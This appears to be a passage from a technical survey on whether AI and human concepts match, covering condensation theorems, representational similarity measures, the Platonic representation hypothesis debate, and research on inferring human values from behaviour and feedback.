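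Going the other way, we can take any set of given variables in a condensation and collect all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. Together these latents mediate between the variables, but we may need all of the variables except one to recover them, whereas we can recover a natural latent from any one variable. For example, two reports on one stretch of a river and a third on another stretch all share the season and the nitrate level, and the first two also share the health of the fish in their stretch. We can recover all of this from any two of the reports, but we can't recover the health of the fish from the third alone. The collected latents form a natural latent in the usual sense only if the set has no such lower-level structure, meaning no latents shared by more than one of the variables but not all.

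Condensation can therefore match many concepts at different levels, but its guarantee for each is weaker. A latent lower in a hierarchy translates only together with everything above it, while a natural latent translates on its own. Condensation also requires Bob's variables to have the right independence at every level, whereas for a natural latent he needs only one variable that mediates.

### Preferences over part of a bundle

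Suppose the nitrate level is the same throughout the river and, in the river's usual condition, each stretch has healthy fish with probability 0.9 when nitrate is low and 0.1 when it is high. Alice and Bob each have a latent for nitrate and one for each stretch. Alice's latent for a stretch records whether its fish are healthy, while Bob's records whether they are doing as the nitrate level would suggest. Storing departures from a prediction is a common way to save space.

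If every report reveals the nitrate level and the health of the fish, both models are perfect condensations. Given the nitrate level, each agent's latent for a stretch determines the other's. Without it, Bob's latent says nothing about the fish, which are healthy half the time whether or not they are as expected. If Alice wants healthy fish, her utility function in Bob's variables is:

| | Fish as expected | Fish not as expected |
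|---|---|---|
| Low nitrate | 1 | 0 |
| High nitrate | 0 | 1 |

Now suppose Bob wants the fish to be as expected. His utility is uncorrelated with Alice's, at a distance of 0.71, and when nitrate is high he wants the fish to be dying. Someone who matched their latents by position would wrongly conclude that they agree, because Bob's latent has the same place in the hierarchy as Alice's and contributes to the same reports.

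Eisenstat's stricter *simple score* would not help. It counts each latent's full entropy instead of its entropy given the latents above it. Alice's latent for a stretch then adds 1 bit to the score and Bob's adds 0.47, so it favours the variable that Alice doesn't care about.

A preference over a whole bundle can be translated between agents, because each agent's bundle is a function of the other's. The same is true of a preference over a latent with nothing above it, such as nitrate in this example. To translate a preference over any lower latent, we also have to translate the more general concepts above it, so a designer who defines an AI's goal by a single matching variable may give it the wrong goal.

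### Agreeing on what is given

The theorems compare two condensations of the same given variables, and the choice of these variables affects which concepts appear. Suppose that in the first example Bob combines the four reports on each river into one, leaving him two given variables instead of eight. His perfect condensation has one shared latent, the season, and a seven-bit remainder for each river. The remainders still contain the health of the fish, but it is no longer a separate concept. Although Alice and Bob have seen the same data and both condensed it perfectly, the theorem matches only their concept of the season.

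Some choices of given variables have no perfect condensation. One example is the answers to three questions: whether nitrate is low, whether the fish are healthy, and whether those two answers match. If nitrate and fish health are independent coin tosses, any two answers determine the third, but each pair of answers is independent, so no shared latent can satisfy the first condition. Separate latents use 3 bits, although the three answers together contain only 2.

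As with natural latents, the agents must also assign the same probabilities to the given variables. An algorithmic version of the theory avoids this requirement by working with a single set of data. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a main program that can look up a list of other strings. To score a set of observations, we delete as many strings as possible while the program still produces those observations, then add up the lengths of what remains. For a picture of two red squares on a black background, the main program handles the background, one string describes a red square in general, and two more describe the individual squares. A question about one red pixel scores poorly because it needs three strings, while a question about a whole square needs the same three strings but scores close to the best possible.

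This version handles pieces of information smaller than one bit poorly. In a random sequence where 70% of the bits are 1s, each bit contains about 0.88 bits of information, but no string in the list can be shorter than one bit. Taking the 70% into account doesn't improve the score unless the program stores several bits together, which worsens the score for questions about a few of them. In an apparently unpublished remedy by Eisenstat, the main program assigns probabilities to the other strings, and each string is measured by its probability instead of its length. A 1 would then count as about 0.51 bits and a 0 as about 1.74, which averages 0.88 over the sequence.

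### Do real minds organise information this way?

Near-optimal organisation assumes that the clerk in the notebook picture fetches every notebook with a relevant label and can't decide partway through that some are unnecessary. If the clerk could, the system with the least retrieval would have a separate compressed answer for each combination of questions, with no shared concepts. Counting storage as well as retrieval would restore some sharing, but the present theorems don't cover that trade-off. Like the theorems about natural latents, the score also doesn't measure how hard the information is to decode. A brain or a neural network has to limit its computation, so it might reasonably duplicate information or store it in a form that scores badly.

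Nobody has shown that a trained network meets the conditions of the theorems. In April 2026 one researcher calculated the score for features of small language models, up to GPT-2 small. The given variables were the words at each position in a short text, and the latents were yes-or-no features extracted from the model's internal activity. One method learned a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. It achieved 86% of the possible saving on artificial data with known shared concepts. On the openings of children's stories, it still beat principal component analysis, the standard statistical method, but by a smaller margin.

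The order reversed on a task in which the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared. The dictionary's best features each recognised a single word, while the principal components each split the list into coarse groups. Four features that each recognise one word in 50 together carry about 0.6 bits, but four that each respond to a fifth of the words can carry up to 2.9. The score therefore depends on how well the features fit the shared concept. Eisenstat's theorems predict that two sets of features with good scores contain the same concepts, but the experiment did not test this.

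The evidence on that point is discouraging so far. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2026) describes how the features in such dictionaries vary from one training run to another. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the training doesn't aim for a low conditioned score and the resulting features may be far from achieving a low score. A direct test would need two sets of features that both score well on the same given variables. Finding them will be laborious, because the number of sets of variables a latent could contribute to doubles with each variable added and passes a quadrillion at fifty variables.

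## Measuring whether humans and AI systems represent things alike

The theorems about natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two agents' concepts must match. To find out how well people's concepts match those of existing AI systems, researchers compare their *representations*, the internal patterns that encode particular items. A neural network's representation of a photograph is a list of numbers, one for each unit in some layer. The second-last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 4,096 units.

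*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems arrange the same items in the same way. For example, if people find an eel more like a trout than like a snake, we can check whether the network's vector for the eel is also closer to the trout's. We compare arrangements because we can't compare two such lists number by number. The fifth number in one network has no connection with the fifth in another, the lists may have different lengths, and for a person we usually have no list at all.

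### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares how two systems represent the same set of items. For each system, we fill in a table with the dissimilarity of every pair of items. This can be the distance between two vectors for a network, or an average rating for people. We then correlate the two tables, entry by entry.

Four items make six pairs. Suppose people and an image network give these (invented) dissimilarities for a trout, an eel, a heron and a snake:

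| Pair | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Trout and eel | 1 | 4 |
| Eel and snake | 4 | 1 |
| Trout and snake | 5 | 5 |
| Heron and snake | 6 | 7 |
| Trout and heron | 7 | 6 |
| Eel and heron | 8 | 8 |

People group the eel with the other fish, and the network groups it with the other long, thin animal. The correlation between the columns is 0.68. If we trust only the order of the entries and correlate their ranks instead, it is 0.89. Researchers use both versions, so two published RSA scores are not always comparable.

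The choice of items matters even more. Suppose we add a bicycle, and both people and the network give it a dissimilarity of 20 from every animal. The correlation rises from 0.68 to 0.98, although the disagreement about the eel is as large as before. A set of items from very different categories will produce a high score for any two systems that can tell those categories apart.

### Three other measures

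*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses a table of inner products, which are large when two vectors are long and point the same way. We first centre each table by moving the average of all the vectors to zero. If K and L are the centred tables, then

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating one system's space or rescaling it uniformly makes no difference. Directions in which the items vary a lot dominate the score, so CKA can be high when two systems agree on a few broad contrasts and on little else.

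*Procrustes alignment* compares the points themselves. We centre both sets, then rotate, reflect and uniformly rescale one to bring its items as close as possible to their counterparts in the other. The score is the remaining squared distance.

To compute *nearest-neighbour overlap*, we list each item's k nearest neighbours in each system, find the fraction that appear on both lists, and average over the items. Changes in the distances between items don't affect the score as long as each item's k nearest neighbours stay the same.

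If we treat the numbers in the animal table as squared distances, the measures give the following results:

| Measure | Result for the four animals |
|---|---|
| RSA | 0.68 |
| RSA on ranks | 0.89 |
| CKA | 0.85 |
| Procrustes | 13% of the squared spread remains after the best fit |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0.50 (0.33 expected by chance) |

All five results describe the same disagreement about one eel, so saying that two systems are "85% aligned" means little without naming the measure.

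The measures also differ in the scores they give unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA, RSA and Procrustes scores rise with a network's width, the number of units in a layer, even when two representations are unrelated. If both are noise with d dimensions, their CKA for n items averages about d/(n + d), which is 0.89 for 1,024 items and 8,192 dimensions. Real representations vary mostly in fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it still raises scores more for larger networks. Nearest-neighbour overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours compared for each item.

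Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs, and so more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling one system's items, so that the trout in one list might be paired with the heron in the other, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search over layers. If s is the real score and c is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

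### Asking people which object doesn't belong

Researchers can fill in a table for people by asking them to rate the similarity of pairs on a scale or to arrange many pictures by similarity. In the *odd-one-out* task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. If someone shown a trout, an eel and a snake picks the snake, that implies the trout and the eel are the most similar pair. The network in our example would pick the trout instead. In the other three possible triplets, both people and the network would pick the heron.

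Which two objects people pair depends on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but pair the milk with wine if wine replaces the table. The similarity of two objects is the probability that people pair them, averaged over all possible third objects.

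THINGS, a widely used collection, has 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects. They came from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). But the collection covers less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion triplets that 1,854 objects can form. Researchers therefore fit a model that gives each object a weight on each of a few dozen dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", using the weights that best predict the observed choices. They then use the model to predict the choices for the remaining triplets.

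People also disagree with each other, so even the best possible prediction would match a person's choice only about two thirds of the time, a limit called the *noise ceiling*. Guessing would match it a third of the time. A network that matches 60% of human choices is therefore only about 7 percentage points below the ceiling. Because people disagree, "the human table" is an average, and it may not describe the person whose preferences we want to compare with an AI's.

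### How closely object concepts match

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected odd-one-out choices at three levels. Coarse triplets mix broadly different categories, fine ones stay within a category, and boundary ones test whether an image falls outside the category of the other two. They compared several image networks with people, then retrained the networks to be more human-like. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched people's:

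| Kind of triplet | Networks as first trained | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Fine | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Boundary | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

The networks could already tell one everyday category from another, which is what developers train many of them to do. They did much worse at relating the categories to each other, and the weakest was barely better than chance. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better image networks. (Some scores exceed the agreement among people because a network only has to match the majority's choice.)

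For the retraining, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to one large network so that it predicted the THINGS choices with 61.7% accuracy, against a ceiling of 66.7%. They used this network to label many new triplets of photographs, and trained the other networks to reproduce its labels. Lizards then moved closer to other animals in the networks' representations. So a modest amount of human data can remove most of the coarse mismatch. Whether this also helps a network learn what people value is a separate question.

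A single similarity score may not show why two systems match. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) gave VGG-16 the same odd-one-out task as human participants. They then fitted the same kind of model to the network's 20 million choices and to people's choices, which produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The RSA correlation between the two was 0.55. Raters classed most of the human dimensions as semantic, meaning they concern what an object is or is for. Many more of the network's dimensions were visual or a mix of visual and semantic.

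The best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but even these could differ in meaning. Both systems had a dimension that seemed to stand for animals. The human one was consistently high for animals, while the network's was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh, perhaps because photographs of animals often include them. Mahner and colleagues also found many triplets where people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. This resembles spurious unanimity about options. An auditor who checked only the choices would expect the agreement to continue on new images, but it might not.

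Language models can produce similar structure. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from models about the same 1,854 objects and derived 66 dimensions that people could mostly interpret. The dimensions also corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Du and colleagues describe the match with people as close but not exact. Xinhua (2025) reports that models trained on images as well as text made the more human-like choices. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, so these results come from systems several generations old.

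*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's concepts had much the same structure whether they listed features, picked the odd one out or rated pairs, but the structure of GPT-3's concepts changed with the task. A comparison based on one task would therefore reflect the task as much as the model. Anyone repeating Du and colleagues' experiment on a current model should use at least two tasks.

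### Categories and typical members

RSA compares distances, but preferences over outcomes depend on categories. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared categories directly in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments, in which people had also rated how typical each item was of its category. For each of more than 40 language models, they then used an algorithm to group the same words by how close together their vectors were.

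The comparison between the models' groups and the human categories used adjusted mutual information, which measures how much information one partition gives about another. The score is 0 when the partitions match no better than chance and 1 when they are identical. The models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

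The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so we might expect the vector for "robin" to be closer to the one for "bird". The correlation between closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. Within each model, the layers that best separated the categories did worse on typicality than the input layer.

Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories by adding two quantities, with a lower total being better: the information a category gives about which item one has, in bits, and the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. The models' groups had a lower total than the human categories for every number of groups tested. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" distinctions that help with flexible reasoning. But some of the models'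 advantage may come from the method, because the grouping algorithm picks groups that make the second quantity small, whereas people formed their categories without regard to any model's vectors. A lower total also didn't predict a better score on a standard test of knowledge.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's idea that what we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. If the hypothesis is true and human concepts are also close to that shared model, an AI's concepts should become easier to translate into human ones as AI improves.

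The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Vision models processed the pictures and language models processed the captions. The overlap between two models was the average fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that they shared. More capable language models had more overlap with vision models. The overlap was far above chance but low in absolute terms. For one typical pair of models it was 0.135, so they shared between one and two of every ten neighbours on average.

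Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with their calibration on 204 pairs of models. The correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. They suggested an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead, in which models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or the overall layout.

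Neighbours are only as close as the set of items allows, however. With 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. With a million, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in another pose. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set and measured the overlap again:

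| | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Overlap of the single nearest neighbour | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The overlap stayed stable when k grew with the set, so that the neighbours were always the closest 1% of items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that part of the fall in overlap reflects the finer comparison. But two vision models, or two language models, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the enlarged sets, so models can agree on fine details even though pairs that mix vision with language do not.

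Short captions omit details, which could explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested this with detailed machine-written captions for photographs in 1,000 categories. Longer captions improved alignment, but the gains stopped by about 250 words. At that point, vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% on RSA, which counts every distinction in the ordering. Newer language models didn't help much either. Among 55 models, those that beat the best of Huh and colleagues' set on tests of reasoning or knowledge were less aligned than the original trend predicted.

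Two further papers dispute what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global structure is misleading, because the local measure used only the identity of neighbours while the global ones used distances. The paper introduces a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each model, it joins all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links that two models share. This measure also rose with capability after calibration. The trend flattened when the lengths of shared links had to match too, but that requirement was severe. At the middle of the three settings tested, a 1% difference in length reduced a link's contribution from 1 to 0.37.

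Shi and colleagues reply that the shortest network always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up about 88% of the links the models share. The new global measure therefore mostly repeats the local one. They also question the calibration that removed the trend in CKA. The correction for choosing the best pair of layers is larger for some models than others, and in one family of language models it turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, calibrated CKA kept its trend. All sides of this debate have strong evidence for shared coarse structure, but whether the overall layout converges remains open.

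### Convergence on the world or on human records

Models might converge because they all learn the structure of the world, or because they all train on things people made. The photographs in their training data show what people thought worth photographing, mostly at human scale, and the text uses human categories. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures broadens the data, but people still designed the instruments and decided what to record. Koepke and colleagues think we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories.

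A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the idiosyncrasies of any one dataset should matter less as the data become more varied. If models trained on very different sources still converged, the world would be a more likely explanation than quirks of the data. The comparisons above can't test this, since all the models in them learned from human records. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to inferring from convergence alone that two systems have found a single underlying reality, because their representations can be correlated without representing the same thing.

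The second explanation is partly reassuring for comparing an AI with a person, because a system trained on human records should pick up human categories. But it gives us no reason to expect those categories to last if the system later learns mainly from its own sensors and experiments, as the AI that monitors nitrate in our river could.

### Matching spaces without paired examples

All the measures so far require knowing which item in one system corresponds to which in the other. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that for some text models the geometry alone is enough to recover this correspondence. Their method, vec2vec, takes *embeddings*, vectors that represent whole passages of text, from two models that have processed different texts. It learns to translate each model's vectors into the other's space through a shared intermediate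 space. Training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from real vectors, that yield the original vectors when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between items.

To test it, Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 8,192 new texts and checked whether the closest real vector belonged to the same text. For models built on different base networks, it did 82% to 100% of the time. Leaving the vectors unchanged or using standard matching algorithms did no better than chance for these models. This is the strongest evidence that separately trained systems can share detailed structure.

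The method works less broadly than the word "universal" suggests. The researchers trained the translators on questions and answers based on Wikipedia. The translators mostly did well on tweets, but on medical records their accuracy was between 1% and 60% for 18 of the 20 pairs of models. Translating into the space of CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, succeeded at most 35% of the time. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. Training also needed a lot of data. Accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from one of the models, but 1% with 10,000. THINGS has only 1,854 objects, which is too few to apply the method to people's existing similarity judgements.

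Geometry can also suggest a wrong match. In the animal example, the network's table is exactly the people's table with the trout and the snake swapped. Any method given only the two unlabeled shapes would match the people's trout with the network's snake and report a perfect fit. The same problem arose with the toggle switch. Large collections of text probably have few such symmetries, which would explain why vec2vec works, but a small set of concepts may have several.

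### What similar geometry leaves open about preferences

Suppose the human and the AI both represent the river's oxygen level, and their representations of every level are identical. All the measures then give perfect scores. This shared geometry determines which states are similar, but each agent can still draw the boundary between healthy and unhealthy fish at any level. If the human counts the fish as healthy only at 6 milligrams of oxygen per litre or more, and the AI counts them as healthy from 4, they disagree about every state in between. If oxygen is expensive to supply, an AI that wants healthy fish will hold the level just above 4, where it counts the fish as healthy and the human does not.

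Comparing the categories themselves, as Shani and colleagues did, would reveal this difference, but the result is still an average over the items tested. In the river's usual condition, the human's fish categories and the AI's nitrate categories have an adjusted mutual information of 0.53, about the same as the language models' score against human categories. After the dosing, it is about 0.1. Mutual information doesn't show which categories correspond, so even this low score doesn't reveal that low nitrate has become a sign of dying fish.

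Unusual items hardly affect any of these averages. Suppose an RSA study uses 1,000 items, 10 of them unusual. Only 2% of the pairs include an unusual item, so if two systems agree perfectly about all the other pairs and have nothing in common on these, the correlation is still about 0.98. Adding ordinary items would bring it closer to 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes more generally that two representations can have the same structure on one distribution of inputs and differ elsewhere, so any claim of convergence should specify the distribution.

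A distinction can also matter a great deal to someone even if it contributes little to the geometry of the representation. In Koepke and colleagues' photographs, three directions of variation account for 80% of the weight in CKA. Whether a fish is alive or dead might change its picture less than the colour of the water does. An auditor who wants to know if an AI shares a particular human concern therefore needs items that differ in that respect and are otherwise alike. These should include items that are rare now but that the AI could make common. For the river, that means many pictures of dying fish in clear, low-nitrate water.

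## Whether similar representations lead to similar values

Two agents can represent every oxygen level identically and still disagree about which levels are good enough. But several researchers have argued that shared concepts matter a great deal for shared values. Their work bears on three claims. The weakest is that nobody can tell whether two agents' values agree unless the agents share concepts. A stronger claim is that shared concepts help an AI learn what a person values. The strongest is that an AI with human-like concepts will have human-like values.

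### Concept alignment as a prerequisite

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues compare an Aristotelian physicist with a Newtonian one. Both use the word "motion", but the Aristotelian tries to explain changes of quality, while the Newtonian tries to explain how projectiles move. They would struggle to agree on which scientific questions are worth pursuing because they don't agree on what the questions are about. People usually have an easier time with each other because they already conceive of the world in similar ways. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* similarly argues that we can compare or contest a value judgement only if we can make sense of the description of the situation it concerns. It grants that current training methods work where people and AI systems already share concepts.

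This claim is nearly right if it is about stating agreement, since nobody can compare two utility functions until the functions take the same inputs. But neither agent has to use those inputs in its own thinking. An outsider can compare the human and the AI on the river's four cells even though neither thinks in those terms. The comparison requires a correspondence between the agents' concepts, which can exist even if they have no concept in common. If the agents have to establish their agreement by talking, without an outsider, at least one of them must be able to express the other's concepts.

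### Inferring concepts and rewards together

An AI may have to work out what people value by watching them act. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer looks for a reward function that would make a person's actions a sensible plan. Which reward function fits depends on how the observer thinks the person understands the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane who doesn't know what a bike lane is. An observer who assumes the person does know may conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

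In a longer example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building, but she thinks all the buildings are locked. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked wrongly infers that she prefers the restaurant.

The usual method calculates the probability of a reward function R given the person's path ζ:

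P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R).

It assumes that the person plans with the true transition function T, which specifies where each action leads. Rane and colleagues instead infer R together with T̃, the simplified transition function that the person actually plans with:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

They call T̃ the person's *construal* of the task.

To see how this works, suppose we watch Alice on three mornings. On the first, both shops open onto the street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is in the courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and otherwise goes to the one she can reach. The (invented) probabilities of the three visits are then:

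| Alice prefers | Alice knows about the doors | Probability of the three visits |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.05 |

An observer who considers only the first two rows and starts with equal odds on each becomes 95% confident that Alice prefers the restaurant, while one who starts with equal odds on all four rows becomes 91% confident that she prefers the bakery.

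This depends on the first morning, when the doors made no difference. Without that morning, the second observer would give the bakery a probability of only about 35%. Joint inference therefore needs some behaviour from situations where the missing concept doesn't matter.

Rane and colleagues also cite a formal limit on how much the observer can lose by ignoring construals. On the true task, the policies learned by the two methods differ in value by at most

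γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁,

where γ is the discount factor, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and the last term is the largest gap between the true and construed probabilities for any action. They conclude that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch. But an upper limit shows only how bad the loss could be. If every action has one certain result, a single door that Alice wrongly believes is locked raises the last term to its maximum of 2. For any γ above 1/2, the limit is then larger than the greatest possible difference between any two policies, so it rules nothing out.

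Their simulations are better evidence. Simulated walkers crossed grids containing solid blocks, some of which had a passable square called a notch. Each walker preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one, and either used the notches or treated whole blocks as obstacles. The usual method and joint inference did equally well when the walker used the notches. A walker that ignored notches but preferred pink could reach the pink goal in only one of three grids. The usual method confidently inferred that this walker preferred yellow, while joint inference correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

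Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked them which goal each walker preferred.

| Walker | People who inferred the right preference |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

Most people got the difficult case right. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with joint inference and 0.76 with the usual method, though each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might not notice the notches, so a goal could seem inaccessible to them. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's concepts when prompted, but it doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted.

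The results support a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. The successful observer knows that notches are passable but the walker doesn't, so their concepts still differ after the observer has worked out what the walker wants. The observer needs an accurate model of the walker's concepts but doesn't have to adopt them.

That model has to be among the possibilities the observer considers. Rane and colleagues supplied the two construals by hand and acknowledge that real situations have countless features. A later paper, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), extends the approach to habits of attention, such as a tendency to ignore ice. It models a construal as a choice of which objects to include in a picture of the task. An observer can use this method to discover that a person overlooks something, but not that the person has a concept the observer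 lacks. For example, an AI that models only nitrate could not explain the behaviour of someone trying to protect fish.

### Learning values from feedback

People can also tell an AI directly how good its actions are. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether human-like representations make this kind of learning faster and safer. Each agent had a fixed table of similarities between 50 actions and predicted similar ratings for similar actions. If someone penalises such an agent for stealing sweets, it should avoid other thefts without trying them first.

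In the first experiments, each action had an invented moral score, and the researchers calculated the perfectly aligned table from these scores. They made less aligned tables by replacing up to 50 of the scores with random ones. In each round, the agent chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of that action's true score. Over more than 2,300 runs with three learning algorithms, agents with better-aligned tables received higher scores (correlations of 0.65 to 0.75), took fewer immoral actions (−0.70 to −0.80) and needed fewer rounds to learn (−0.61 to −0.74). Agents with badly corrupted tables did worse than a standard method that uses no similarities. But the perfectly aligned table was calculated from the moral scores, so it already contained much of what the agent had to learn.

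The experiments with human data are a better test. The 50 actions were now short descriptions such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". One group of people rated how similar the actions were, and another rated how moral they were, from 0 to 100. The agents' similarity tables came from 20 language models, whose correlations with the human table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Each agent learned from feedback on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, and then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Alignment had these correlations with the results:

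| Result | While learning | With new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Average moral rating of the chosen actions | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Number of actions rated below 50 | 0.14 | −0.69 |

More human-like tables helped most with new actions. However, the better-aligned agents took slightly more immoral actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra actions were only just below the cut-off of 50, and that these agents took far fewer of the worst ones. They repeated the experiment with nine other qualities and found the same thing for compassion, integrity and loyalty. Alignment improved the choice of new actions for every quality except difficulty, perhaps because how hard something is depends on who is doing it.

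The most important similarities were those between the actions with feedback and the new ones. For morality, alignment on these pairs alone correlated at 0.77 with the average rating of new actions. An AI that learns about the river from feedback in ordinary conditions would therefore need to judge the similarity between unusual and ordinary conditions much as humans do.

Human-like representations don't help with every task. When the reward was the length of an action's description, agents with the human table averaged 70 points while learning, and agents with a table based on length averaged 80. When the reward was based on morality, agents with the human table averaged 80 points and took about 38 immoral actions in 1,000 rounds, while agents with the length table averaged 44 points and took about 594. The human table works for morality because people tend to give similar moral ratings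 to actions they consider similar.

Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models choose actions directly and found a correlation of only 0.10 between alignment and reward. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral action per run, presumably because their developers had already trained them on human preferences, so there was little room for better representations to improve their behavior.

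The paper describes representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient, and kernel regression, one of the algorithms it uses, shows why. Kernel regression predicts each rating as a weighted sum of the ratings received so far. If we measure ratings from the middle of the scale, flipping the sign of every rating received flips the sign of every prediction. An agent whose similarity table matched a human's perfectly would therefore learn, from the same examples, to predict the ratings of a teacher who rewards cruelty just as accurately as those of a teacher who rewards kindness.

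### Why very low alignment can also help

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that less alignment isn't always worse. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like a trout than like a snake?" Because the student represents the familiar objects differently, a share ε of the answers are wrong in the student's terms. Each answer then provides

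1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information.

| Share of answers that are wrong for the student | Useful information per answer | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |

A student for whom 90% of the answers are wrong can reverse them all, leaving only 10% wrong. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which students with high or low alignment need fewer examples to learn than students in between.

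Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. They found a roughly U-shaped relationship between a network's alignment with humans and its performance at *few-shot learning*, which means learning new categories from a few examples. The most aligned networks performed best. The pattern also appeared in tests with unusual images. On photographs chosen because they fool most classifiers, the five most aligned networks averaged 60% accuracy, compared with 10% for five networks with average alignment and 31% for the five least aligned.

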